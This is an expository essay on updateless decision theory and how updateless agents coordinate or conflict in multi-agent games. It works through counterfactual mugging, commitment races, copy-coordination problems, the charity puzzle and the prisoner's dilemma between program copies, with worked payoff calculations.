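# Coordination and conflict among updateless agents

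## What is an updateless agent, and what changes when it meets another one?

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice for agents whose behaviour others can predict. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the work on it since. In ordinary decision theory, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it observes, then takes whichever action looks best given the revised beliefs. Such an agent is called updateful. An updateless agent instead uses its prior, the probabilities it holds before making those observations, to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It then follows that policy even when what it has seen makes another action look better. Economists call a judgement made from the prior, before any observation, ex ante.

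The theory gives clear, though sometimes strange, answers for a single updateless agent facing a fixed world. The answers become much less clear when there are two such agents, for a reason already visible in the definitions.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. On tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and hands over $1,000 if the agent would have paid. The agent hears about all this only after the toss, and the coin has come up heads. (Nesov's own version has a prize of $10,000 and puts the request on tails. The smaller prize keeps the sums easy.)

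An updateful agent will not pay. It has learned that the coin landed heads, so the tails branch now has probability zero, and paying is a loss of $100 with nothing to set against it. Before the toss the same agent would have judged otherwise. A policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

and a policy of refusing is worth $0. An updateful agent that got wind of the game in advance would therefore want to bind itself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. Without the warning there is no contract, and the agent keeps its $100. Its goals never changed, yet what it wants done on heads depends on when somebody asks. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. An updateless agent needs neither the warning nor the contract. It pays, because it still gives both branches the weight they had in its prior.

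The objection to paying is that the coin has already landed. Nesov stipulates that nothing else in reality will change and that Omega never comes back, so the $100 is gone. In the discussion under his post, defenders of paying answered that an agent that wants to be the sort that pays has to pay when asked. They are right about what Omega rewards, but an agent that has already seen the coin land against it still gains nothing by paying. The dispute is over whether the agent should choose from the standpoint it had before the toss or the one it has after, and arithmetic can't settle that. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor makes a more practical argument in *UDT1.01* (2024). If an AI will predictably rewrite its decision procedure as soon as it can modify itself, work on the original procedure is wasted, so it is better to study procedures that an agent would want to keep.

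The $450 also depends on the prior more than the story suggests. If Omega guesses the agent's policy correctly with probability q, paying is worth 500q − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 500(1 − q), so paying is better only if q exceeds 0.55. It also matters which predictor the agent expects to meet. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, a predictor that rewards only agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also pays $1,000, and the agent expects No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 450(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent. An updateless agent therefore pays only if its prior favours paying, and it sticks with whichever policy its prior favours.

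An updateless agent still uses evidence. In an example from Dai's post, an urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without being replaced. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that turned up. The best policy is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. Ordinary updating would produce the same numbers. An updateless agent uses its observations to determine which part of its policy applies, but it doesn't remove the other branches from the sum.

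### UDT1.0 and UDT1.1

Dai treats the agent as a program S that takes an input x, representing everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in more than one place. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's body runs S if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega may run S on the input "heads" to predict what the agent would have done. In that case S returns the same output in both places, so the agent's choice also determines Omega's prediction.

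UDT1.0, the original version, looks for the best action at the observation the agent has actually received:

on observing x, output the action a that maximises E[U | S(x) = a]

Here U is the agent's utility and E is the expectation under its prior. The condition S(x) = a means "my program outputs a when its input is x". The agent uses its observation only to identify the input x for which it is choosing an output, and does not condition on having seen x.

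UDT1.1 searches over whole policies instead:

find the policy π that maximises E[U | S = π], then, on observing x, output π(x)

The condition S = π means that the program follows policy π at every input. The two versions agree in counterfactual mugging. Paying on heads has a prior expected utility of 450 and refusing has 0, counting a dollar as one unit. Heads is the only observation at which the agent acts, so choosing an action is equivalent to choosing a policy. The versions differ when payoffs depend on the combination of the agent's actions at several observations. In those cases UDT1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, and Dai introduced UDT1.1 in 2010 to fix this.

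Nobody could run UDT1.1 as written. *UDT1.01* counts the policies. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, a ten-step problem contains 1,023 histories at which the agent might have to act, which makes 2 to the power 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. Diffractor also points out that the formula requires an enormous amount of knowledge. Everything an agent would normally learn about its environment, including which things in it make predictions and how well, has to be in the prior from the start. That assumption is fairly harmless in a toy problem with a coin, but much less so when the environment includes another agent doing the same calculation.

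### Two games

Game theorists can represent an encounter between agents as a tree, which shows the moves in order, or as a table, which gives only the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* describes the table as the high-level view. The table suits updateless agents well because an agent that settles its whole policy in advance has, in effect, one choice to make, and each row or column can stand for a policy.

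In a payoff table one player picks the row and the other picks the column. Each cell holds two numbers, the row player's payoff and then the column player's. The most familiar example is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In this table, defecting is always the best response because it yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only one here, yet moving to mutual cooperation would raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 2. That move would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off,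 but neither player in the prisoner's dilemma can bring it about by acting alone.

Chicken has a different difficulty. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver's best response is to go straight if the other swerves, gaining 1 instead of 0, and to swerve if the other goes straight, losing 1 instead of 10. So there are two Nash equilibria in which each driver picks a definite action, and in both, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. There is also a third, in which both drivers randomise. Of the first two, each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, but both are Pareto improvements on the crash.

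### Commitment and logical time

A player can sometimes gain by giving up an option. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) uses the standard example from the game of chicken, in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver's best response to a car that cannot turn is to swerve, which gives the driver without a wheel a payoff of 1. If both throw out their wheels before either notices the other doing it, they get −10 each. Kokotajlo writes that going updateless is like making a whole batch of commitments at once. This is because a policy already contains a response to everything the other side might do. Each driver would want to commit before the other does, which is the start of what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

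"Before" here refers to logical time, the order in which agents take account of each other's choices in their reasoning, which can differ from clock order. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* illustrates this with game theorists' use of "simultaneous": two players move simultaneously if each chooses without knowing the other's action, even if the choices are hours apart. The order depends on who has information about whom, and an agent can get information about another agent by thinking, without observing anything. Suppose Bob works out on Sunday that Ann, who won't think about the matter until Monday, is going to drive straight, so he decides to swerve. Bob decided first by the calendar, but Ann came first in logical time, because he took account of her choice and she didn't take account of his.

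Being late in logical time is often an advantage, since a late agent knows more. In the game of chicken, though, it can be better to be early, because the other driver then has to adjust. Logical time is an informal notion, and it is hard to apply when Ann and Bob are predicting each other, because each would then be later than the other.

### Why a second agent makes a difference

This awkwardness does not arise with a single agent. *UDT1.01* represents the environment as a function that takes a policy and the history so far and returns the probabilities of the next observation. Omega fits this description because it responds to the agent's policy by a rule that stays fixed while the agent searches. The environment does not choose a policy of its own in reply, so the agent can in principle evaluate its policies one at a time and keep the best.

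Some opponents in chicken are no harder for an updateless agent to handle than Omega. Suppose the other driver swerves if he predicts that the agent will go straight, and otherwise goes straight himself. Going straight is then worth 1 to the agent and swerving is worth −1, so the agent goes straight. If the other driver goes straight no matter what, going straight is worth −10 and swerving −1, so the agent swerves. In both cases the other driver is just part of the environment, and UDT1.1 needs only a prior that describes him correctly.

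If the other driver is also a UDT1.1 agent, each agent's choice depends on the other's. To evaluate going straight, the first agent has to know which policy the other's search will select if its own policy is to go straight. But the other's search depends on the same kind of fact about the first agent. Computing E[U | S = π] requires an expectation over what the other agent does given π. UDT1.1 doesn't provide that expectation, so it has to come from the prior, and the definition doesn't restrict what the prior contains.

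Dai ran into this in a 2009 forum exchange about punishment. Player A can cheat player B, and B can then punish A. Suppose both players get 0 if A is honest, A gets 1 and B gets −1 if A cheats and goes unpunished, and both get −2 if A cheats and B punishes. Once A has cheated, B does better to let it go, so game theorists, who usually reason backwards from the last move, would predict that A cheats and gets away with it. An updateless B doesn't reason from the fact that A has cheated. If A can predict B, a policy of punishing keeps A honest, and B never has to carry out the punishment. But as Dai pointed out, A can reason the same way. A can decide to cheat whatever B's policy is, expecting B to foresee this and see that punishing would be pointless.

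"Stay honest, punish cheating" and "cheat, never punish" are both Nash equilibria of this game, but working backwards from the last move rules out the honest one. Dai conceded that this method no longer looked reasonable for updateless agents, and that it was unclear what could replace it for narrowing down the possibilities.

He thought the theory as a whole seemed to solve every case of time inconsistency involving a single agent, but that what updateless agents do in games with several players was still an open problem. He thought the missing piece was a theory of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things an agent already knows, such as the output of a program it has the code for but hasn't run. With such a theory, an agent could work out how far its own choice and another agent's are logically correlated, meaning linked because their decision procedures are the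 same or similar, not because either one acts on the other.

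## Do updateless copies coordinate when they want the same thing?

Two copies of one program with the same goal can fail to coordinate if they run UDT1.0, even though they should be the easiest partners an updateless agent could have. Their choices are logically correlated about as strongly as two choices can be, and their goals don't conflict. Dai noticed this failure in the problem that led him to UDT1.1.

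### The copying problem

Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied, and that one copy is numbered 1 and the other 2. Each copy learns its own number and then chooses option A or option B, without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

If copy 1 runs UDT1.0, it has to work out what its choosing A would imply about copy 2, and Dai tried both answers. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. The copies match either way, so both options are worth $0. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options look worth $10. Copy 1 is indifferent, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

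Dropping the correlation doesn't help either. If each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own and gives it a probability r of being A, then choosing A is worth an expected 10(1 − r) dollars and choosing B is worth 10r. Both copies choose the option they think the other is less likely to choose, and since they share the same r, they match again. (At r = ½ they are indifferent and both take A.) UDT1.0 does succeed if the prior treats the copies differently, for example by making copy 1 likely to choose A and copy 2 likely to choose B. Each copy then does best by doing what the prior predicted, but whoever wrote the prior has already solved the coordination problem.

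UDT1.1 puts its number aside at first and evaluates every policy it could follow. There are four:

| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie, so the program needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking whichever comes first on the list. Copy 1 picks "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2", sees 1 and chooses A. Copy 2 picks the same policy, sees 2 and chooses B. Both copies have to use the same tie-breaking rule, because if copy 1 followed the third row and copy 2 the fourth, both would choose A. Copies of one program share the rule automatically, but programs by different authors might not, and Dai claimed the fix only for agents with the same source code and the same preferences.

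The numbers also matter because without them both copies would make the same observation, and a policy would have to give them the same instruction. The best policy would then tell each copy to toss a fair coin, which is worth $5 on average. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) describe the same difficulty in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, using two identical self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both go the same way. If the taxis must follow the same strategy, the best one is again a coin toss, with an average payoff of 1.5.

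Sometimes it isn't even worth trying to choose different actions. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They get 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Robots that can't tell themselves apart could each choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, but exactly one would choose b only about 39 percent of the time, so they do better by all choosing a. If the robots are numbered from 1 to 10, however, UDT1.1 can assign b to robot 1 and c to the rest.

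Some readers of Dai's post thought the copying problem was too easy to be interesting. He replied that he had given a solution himself, but wanted to know whether an agent could find it from logical correlation alone. It couldn't, even though the game effectively had a single player. Dai took this as a bad sign for the harder project of deriving a fair outcome among agents with different goals.

### A shared goal makes the best joint policy stable

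Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to LessWrong, argued in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that an updateless agent need not assume its partners are updateless too, provided all the players have the same utility function. In any such game, he observed, "everyone using UDT" is a Nash equilibrium and gives all the players the highest expected utility they could get.

A joint policy is a list of policies, one for each player. Let π* be the joint policy with the highest expected utility E[U]. If one player switches to another policy while the rest keep theirs, the new joint policy cannot have higher expected utility than π*. All the players maximise the same U, so the player who switched gains nothing. This holds for every player, so π* is a Nash equilibrium.

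This argument doesn't depend on updatelessness or on copies. Emmons and colleagues call the point obvious and trace it to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who made it in 1972. Political scientists have also used it in work on Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that voters who want the same result but have different information do better on average as a group than any one of them would alone. If three voters are each right 70 percent of the time, independently of one another, and each votes for what they believe, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, uses simple properties of common-interest games to address whether rational voters would vote that way. If honest voting does well, the best joint voting strategy does at least as well, and that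 strategy is an equilibrium.

Slepnev wanted the result so that people could use UDT in real life. He had been saying for years that nobody could, because using Dai's formulation with another person would require proving detailed theorems about that person's mind. Under the rule he now proposed, players who all have the same utility function follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and keep to it however their beliefs change during the game. The other players don't have to be copies, only rational enough to follow the same rule, and they have no incentive to cheat.

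The word "simplest" is meant to break ties, but it hides some of the difficulty. In the copying problem, two programs by different authors would have to agree on which of two mirror-image policies is simpler. Slepnev was unsure of the idea and wrote that it kept "flip-flopping" for him.

The proof also requires every player to maximise the same quantity. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently, or players who want the same thing but start from different priors, since they may disagree about which joint policy is best. Small differences in payoffs matter less. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the players' payoffs differ by at most ε, no player can gain more than kε by leaving the best symmetric policy, where k is a constant that depends on the game. This guarantee is weak when k is large.

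### The charity problem

Slepnev listed the copying problem and a puzzle from a commenter called Psy-Kosh among the cases his result covers. Forum members had been arguing about a thought experiment in which copies of one mind wake up in green or red rooms. In a comment headed *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Psy-Kosh pointed out that the same paradox appears without copying. In Psy-Kosh's version, 20 ordinary people can agree on a strategy beforehand. Each then draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. The experimenter puts a choice to everyone with a green marble, and the outcome depends on whether they all consent.

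A later version uses ten people who all care about the same charity. They go into separate rooms, and the experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter picks one of them at random as a "decider". On tails, the experimenter picks nine. All ten learn whether they are deciders, but not who else is. Each decider then answers "yea" or "nay", and the experimenter makes a donation:

| | All deciders answer "yea" | All deciders answer "nay" | Deciders disagree |
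|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads (one decider)** | $100 | $700 | not possible |
| **Tails (nine deciders)** | $1,000 | $700 | $0 |

If everyone plans to answer "yea", the ex ante expected donation is ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550. If everyone plans to answer "nay", the donation is $700 for certain. So the group should agree on "nay".

Now one of them learns that she is a decider. The chance of that was 90 percent on tails and 10 percent on heads, so she should now assign tails a probability of 0.9. "Yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. Every decider can do the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the group ends up with the plan worth $550.

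The 90 percent is correct. The mistake is combining it with the $1,000, because the charity gets $1,000 only if the other eight deciders also answer "yea". If they are keeping to the agreed "nay", a lone "yea" produces a disagreement on tails, so its expected value is 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $100 = $10. Answering "nay" is worth $700, so the decider does best to answer "nay" even after updating.

This holds more generally when nobody predicts anybody. If a player could gain by changing her action after some observation, with everyone else's policy fixed, she could have written that change into her policy in advance and gained ex ante, which the proof in the last section rules out for the best joint policy. An agent may therefore update freely in this game, as long as it takes the other players' policies as given.

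The decider could instead suppose that all the deciders will switch together, as copies would, but then she also has to count the situations in which she isn't a decider. A non-decider should believe heads with probability 0.9 and, if the deciders all answer "yea", should expect 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. Each person has an even chance of being a decider, so the overall expectation is the average of a decider's $910 and a non-decider's $190, which is $550. Another correction, suggested in a forum discussion of the problem, is to give each decider credit for only a share of the donation, since on tails nine people all count the same $1,000. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 per decider, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

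### Partners who do something else

Suppose the other nine people have all decided to answer "yea". A decider who also answers "yea" can expect $910. If she answers "nay", there is a disagreement on tails, so she can expect only 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $700 = $70, and she should therefore answer "yea". A commenter raised this case under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* and suggested that a player is justified in assuming that the others use UDT, though she still needs that assumption. Slepnev accepted the correction.

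She doesn't have to be certain about the others, either. Suppose she thinks they will all answer "yea" with probability c and all answer "nay" otherwise. "Yea" is then worth 900c + 10 dollars and "nay" is worth 700 − 630c, so she should switch to "yea" once c is above about 45 percent. Even if she is sure that "nay" was the better plan for the group, she should follow it only if she thinks there is more than about a 55 percent chance that the others will too.

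Everyone answering "yea" is therefore a Nash equilibrium too, though it is worth $150 less than everyone answering "nay". Slepnev's result guarantees that the best joint policy is an equilibrium, but not that every equilibrium is good. The researcher Abram Demski raised this objection in his reply to Slepnev, using the stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. If each expects the other to hunt hare, both hunt hare, and neither can do better by changing alone. Demski thought that agents who each decided unilaterally, based on some Nash equilibrium, could settle on a worse equilibrium in the same way. Slepnev's proposal therefore looked to him more like UDT1.0 than UDT1.1.

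### Two button games

Slepnev and Demski then disagreed about what UDT1.1 had fixed. Demski argued that it chooses among equilibria, because the best overall strategy is an equilibrium and searching for it amounts to searching for the best equilibrium. Slepnev argued that it corrects how UDT1.0 handles observations, and he offered two games to distinguish the two ideas. In both games, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

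In one game, Alice and Bob both win $100 if both press button 1, and both win $200 if both press button 2. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. This is a stag hunt with a shared payoff, with a good equilibrium and a worse one. Slepnev held that UDT1.0 can solve it. His version of UDT1.0 looks for provable facts of the form "if all my instances that receive observation X take this action, I get this utility". Alice and Bob run the same program and observe the same thing, so the program can prove that pressing button 1 gives $100 and pressing button 2 gives $200, and it presses button 2.

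In the other game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is the best response whatever the other player does, so the game has only one equilibrium and the players don't have to select among several. Slepnev's UDT1.0 still gets stuck. A player told to press button 1 looks for a proof that the payoff is $500 if everyone told to press button 1 does so, but there is no easy proof, because the other player may have received the other instruction. UDT1.1 evaluates whole policies instead, and can prove that obeying every instruction gives $500.

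Demski was not persuaded that UDT1.0 would fail the second game, because an agent that reasons with probabilities would obey unless it thought that obeying made the other agent less likely to obey. He also objected that UDT1.0's success in the first game relied on an assumption about how Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated, and that nothing ensured the agents would believe in that correlation. Slepnev replied that he was working with proofs and Demski with something fuzzier. He conceded that the two versions might be harder to tell apart in a fuzzier setting, and said that nobody would know until someone formalised it.

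Slepnev's and Demski's views both apply to a variant of the first game in which the doors are numbered, so that Alice sees 1 and Bob sees 2. UDT1.0 can no longer prove what either button is worth, because Alice and Bob observe different numbers. UDT1.1 compares four policies, worth $100, $200, $0 and $0, and picks the one in which both press button 2. The search over policies is needed to handle the different observations, as Slepnev held, and it also avoids the $100 equilibrium, as Demski held. Both results depend on Alice and Bob running the same search.

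Slepnev also denied that UDT1.1 is mainly a way of breaking ties. Suppose both copies in Dai's problem get $12 when copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but still get $10 when those choices are swapped. This removes the tie, but UDT1.0 still can't prove how much copy 1 would get by choosing A.

### When separate choices reach the joint optimum

Searching through whole policies takes an enormous amount of computation, so it would help to know when an agent can choose one action at a time and still get the best policy. Diffractor's posts on UDT1.01 treat the agent in each situation it might face as a separate player in one large game, where all the players share a utility function. A UDT1.0 agent acts like one of these players choosing alone.

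Separate choices are safe if the total payoff is a sum of parts and each part depends on only one choice. To maximise f(x) + g(y), an agent can pick the best x and the best y without comparing notes. In the copying problem the payoff doesn't split up like this. Let x be the probability that copy 1 chooses A, and y the probability that copy 2 does. Each copy's expected payoff is

10x(1 − y) + 10(1 − x)y = 10x + 10y − 20xy

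The last term makes the effect of each copy's choice depend on the other's. If copy 1 raises x a little, the payoff changes at the rate 10(1 − 2y), which is positive when y is below ½ and negative when y is above it. So copy 1 can't tell whether to raise or lower x without knowing what copy 2 does.

Copies can sometimes coordinate even when the payoff doesn't split into a separate term for each of them. In Slepnev's game with the instructions, let x and y be the probabilities that Alice and Bob obey. The expected payoff is 100x + 100y + 300xy, which also contains a product. But it rises with x at the rate 100 + 300y, which is positive whatever Bob does. Alice and Bob can each work out separately that they should obey, which supports Demski's doubt that an agent reasoning with probabilities needs UDT1.1 here.

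Diffractor looked for a class of environments in which choices interact little enough to be manageable. The idea was to require that an agent's action in one situation always has the same effect on the probability of any later observation, whatever the agent does in other situations. This makes environments much easier to describe. For a ten-step problem with two actions and two observations, Diffractor's rough formula gives about four million numbers, whereas the unrestricted version needs more than 2 to the power 1,000. It still doesn't make UDT1.0 optimal, as Diffractor showed with what the posts call the Surprise Game. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. The expected utility is

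0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 9/16. Whether fighting is a good idea depends on how likely the agent was to fight, so the agent has to know its own policy before it can judge the action.

Diffractor proposes that agents that can't search every policy improve one gradually. The agent starts with a guess about what it does in each situation, checks whether doing slightly more of some action would raise expected utility, adjusts the guess and repeats. In the Surprise Game, this leads to p = ¼ whether p starts above or below that value. In the copying problem, the policies don't change if both copies start at exactly ½, but any small difference between them grows. If x is 0.6, copy 2 does better by lowering y, which gives copy 1 a reason to raise x further. This continues until copy 1 always chooses A and copy 2 always chooses B.

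The same method can lead to the worse equilibrium in Slepnev's first game. Raising the probability of pressing button 2 helps only if the other player presses it more than a third of the time. Below that, both players move towards button 1 and stay there, getting $100 each. A single forgetful agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a driver passes two identical-looking junctions and can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. If she continues with probability p at each junction, her expected payoff is (1 − p) + 2p². Always continuing would give her 2, but if she changes from always leaving to continuing one time in ten, her payoff drops from 1 to 0.92. UDT1.0 solves this problem because both junctions give the same observation and it considers switching from always leaving to always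 continuing in a single step.

Emmons and colleagues prove that policies of this stuck kind are stable. Suppose that players in symmetric positions share a payoff and all use the same strategy, and that no small change to the shared strategy would improve it. Then no player can gain by deviating alone, even by a large change. If one player could gain by switching to action a, all of them could shift a tiny probability δ towards a. The chance that exactly one of them changes its action would be roughly proportional to δ, and the chance that two or more do would be roughly proportional to δ², which is far smaller. Since a change by exactly one player brings a gain, the small shared change would be an improvement, which contradicts the assumption. So if copies are stuck on a mediocre shared policy, improving the outcome requires reprogramming at least two of them.

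Diffractor expects gradual improvement to work well in practice, because a real agent has so many situations and actions to adjust that it should rarely run out of ways to improve. Experiments by Emmons and colleagues give only limited evidence on this, since their games had two to five players with two to five actions each. They ran two methods of gradual improvement and compared each run with the best strategy found in 20 attempts. In small games with random payoffs, a single run found that strategy up to 93 percent of the time. In larger ones, and in games that reward everyone for choosing the same action, the success rate fell as low as 24 percent. Using the best of ten runs from different random starting points raised it to at least 87 percent.

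## Do updateless agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma?

The copies in the last section had the same goal, but each copy of a selfish program tries to maximize only its own payoff. Slepnev's equilibrium proof doesn't cover selfish copies, and in the prisoner's dilemma each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. People who expect updateless agents to cooperate anyway usually argue either that the agents are alike or that they can read each other's code.

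### The argument from copies

The argument that similar players should cooperate is older than updateless decision theory (UDT). LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a version that Howard published in 1988. The row player, Row, knows that the column player, Column, is equally rational and faces the same situation. Column will therefore make the same choice as Row, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. Each gets 2 if Row cooperates and 1 if Row defects, so Row should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality in 1985. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, presented a theory related to UDT that he said formalised superrationality and allowed mutual cooperation "under certain circumstances".

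Exact copies that receive the same input meet those circumstances. Both run the program S on the same observation, so a policy is a single action. If S cooperates, both copies get 2, and if S defects, both get 1. S should therefore cooperate under both UDT1.0 and UDT1.1.

The meaning of "its own payoff" is less clear here. UDT's utility function scores whole worlds, and a world contains both copies. Dai raises this problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a list of questions he thinks the theory leaves open. People seem to have indexical values, meaning preferences that refer to their own place in the world, such as wanting money for themselves and not for a duplicate. UDT avoids the problem by assuming that agents have no such values. This makes no difference for exact copies, since they do the same thing and get the same payoff, but it matters as soon as their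 situations differ.

The argument from copies fails under causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects, because Row's choice has no effect on Column's. Whether Column cooperates or defects, Row gets 1 more by defecting. A defender of the argument can reply that in each case this compares an outcome that could happen with one that never will, because copies never make different choices.

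Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, illustrates this disagreement with a game in which two players, Row and Column, each choose option 1 or option 2. Both get 0 if both choose option 1, both get 1 if both choose option 2, and both get 2 if their choices differ. The players are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings in a deterministic universe, and they know it. They are therefore certain that their choices will match, so option 2 looks better. But suppose both choose option 2. If Row had chosen option 1 instead, Column's choice would have been the same, and both would have got 2. Causal theorists therefore seem to have a reason to choose option 1, even though they are certain that they will get 0 if they choose it.

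A commenter suggested that each player toss a coin, which would be worth 1.25 on average if the tosses were independent. The commenter then noticed that duplicates' coins would land the same way, so the toss would be worth only 0.5, less than choosing option 2. Schwarz wanted causal decision theory to recommend option 2 but wasn't sure how to get it to do so.

The copy argument doesn't require a perfect match. Suppose an agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability a if the agent itself cooperates, and with probability b if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 2a and defecting is worth 3b + (1 − b), or 1 + 2b. Cooperating is better if

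a − b > ½

For exact copies, a is 1 and b is 0, so a − b is 1. If the players' choices are independent, a equals b, so the agent defects. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, whichever choice that is, then a − b is 2q − 1. The agent should cooperate only if q is above 75 percent.

### What counts as the same choice?

Copies of a program give the same output on the same input, but whether they have made the same choice depends on what that output does for each of them. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* illustrates this with two penny games in which each player says heads or tails. In the first, both players get 1 if they say the same thing and 0 otherwise. An agent playing against its exact copy is certain to win, and it can pick heads for any reason, however arbitrary. In the second, both get 1 if they say different things,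 so the agent's best hope is to toss a coin. But if the copies' random number generators also produce identical results, they get nothing whatever they do.

The mismatching game becomes the matching game if everyone swaps the names of Column's heads and tails. Such renaming makes no difference in classical game theory. It does matter for the copy argument, because that argument relies on the physical fact that two identical machines produce identical symbols, and the payoff table doesn't record which of Row's symbols corresponds to which of Column's.

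The post accepts the copies' reasoning in both games and argues that people should expect less from rationality. They had hoped that rational players who knew each other to be rational would reach a unique and efficient outcome, but here the outcome depends on names even though the players are identical and have the same goal.

Some commenters disputed that the games are the same. One, who worked on distributed computing, pointed out that getting identical processes to agree and getting them to differ are separate problems in that field, and that communication can solve the second. For example, each copy could toss a coin n times and send the other the results as a number. The copy with the smaller number then says heads and the other says tails. With ten tosses, the chance of a tie is 1 in 1,024. The reply was that this assumes the coins are independent. If the copies are perfectly symmetric,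 each already knows what message it will receive, because it knows what it would send.

Another commenter suggested that the players could break the symmetry with their player numbers, as UDT1.1 does in the copying problem. The reply was more damaging to the argument from copies: players who see different numbers have different inputs, so nothing guarantees that twins in the prisoner's dilemma will act alike either.

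A prisoner's dilemma played with buttons shows the difficulty. Suppose button 1 cooperates and button 2 defects on Row's panel, while Column's panel is wired the other way. If the copies can't see which panel they have, they press the same button, and one gets 3 while the other gets 0. If each can see its own wiring, both can cooperate, because the payoffs determine which button on each panel counts as cooperation. The payoffs in the penny games don't do this for heads or tails. But the copies now see different panels. A program can consistently cooperate when it sees Row's panel and defect when it sees Column's, so Row can't infer from its own cooperation that Column will cooperate too.

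### Guards and inmates

Unequal payoffs create the same gap between being copies and acting alike. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a deterministic agent that someone clones and sets to play a prisoner's dilemma against its clone. One of them, chosen at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns its own role, and they can't communicate. In each cell of this table the inmate's payoff comes first:

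| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The post is about functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed and which is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. In the equations in their paper, however, the agent considers only the output for the observation it has made. The guard asks what would follow if the procedure returned "cooperate" on the input "guard". It can infer nothing from this about the output on the input "inmate", so it treats the inmate's action as fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they get −1 and 0 when they could have had 3 and 4.

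Although both clones' outputs come from the same theory, an FDT agent's choice does not affect the other clone's output through that common source, because the agent intervenes directly on its own output. In the causal diagrams that the theory borrows, an intervention cuts the chosen variable off from whatever would normally determine it. According to the post, some common computation may lie behind both outputs, but intervening on one output does not change that computation or, through it, the other output.

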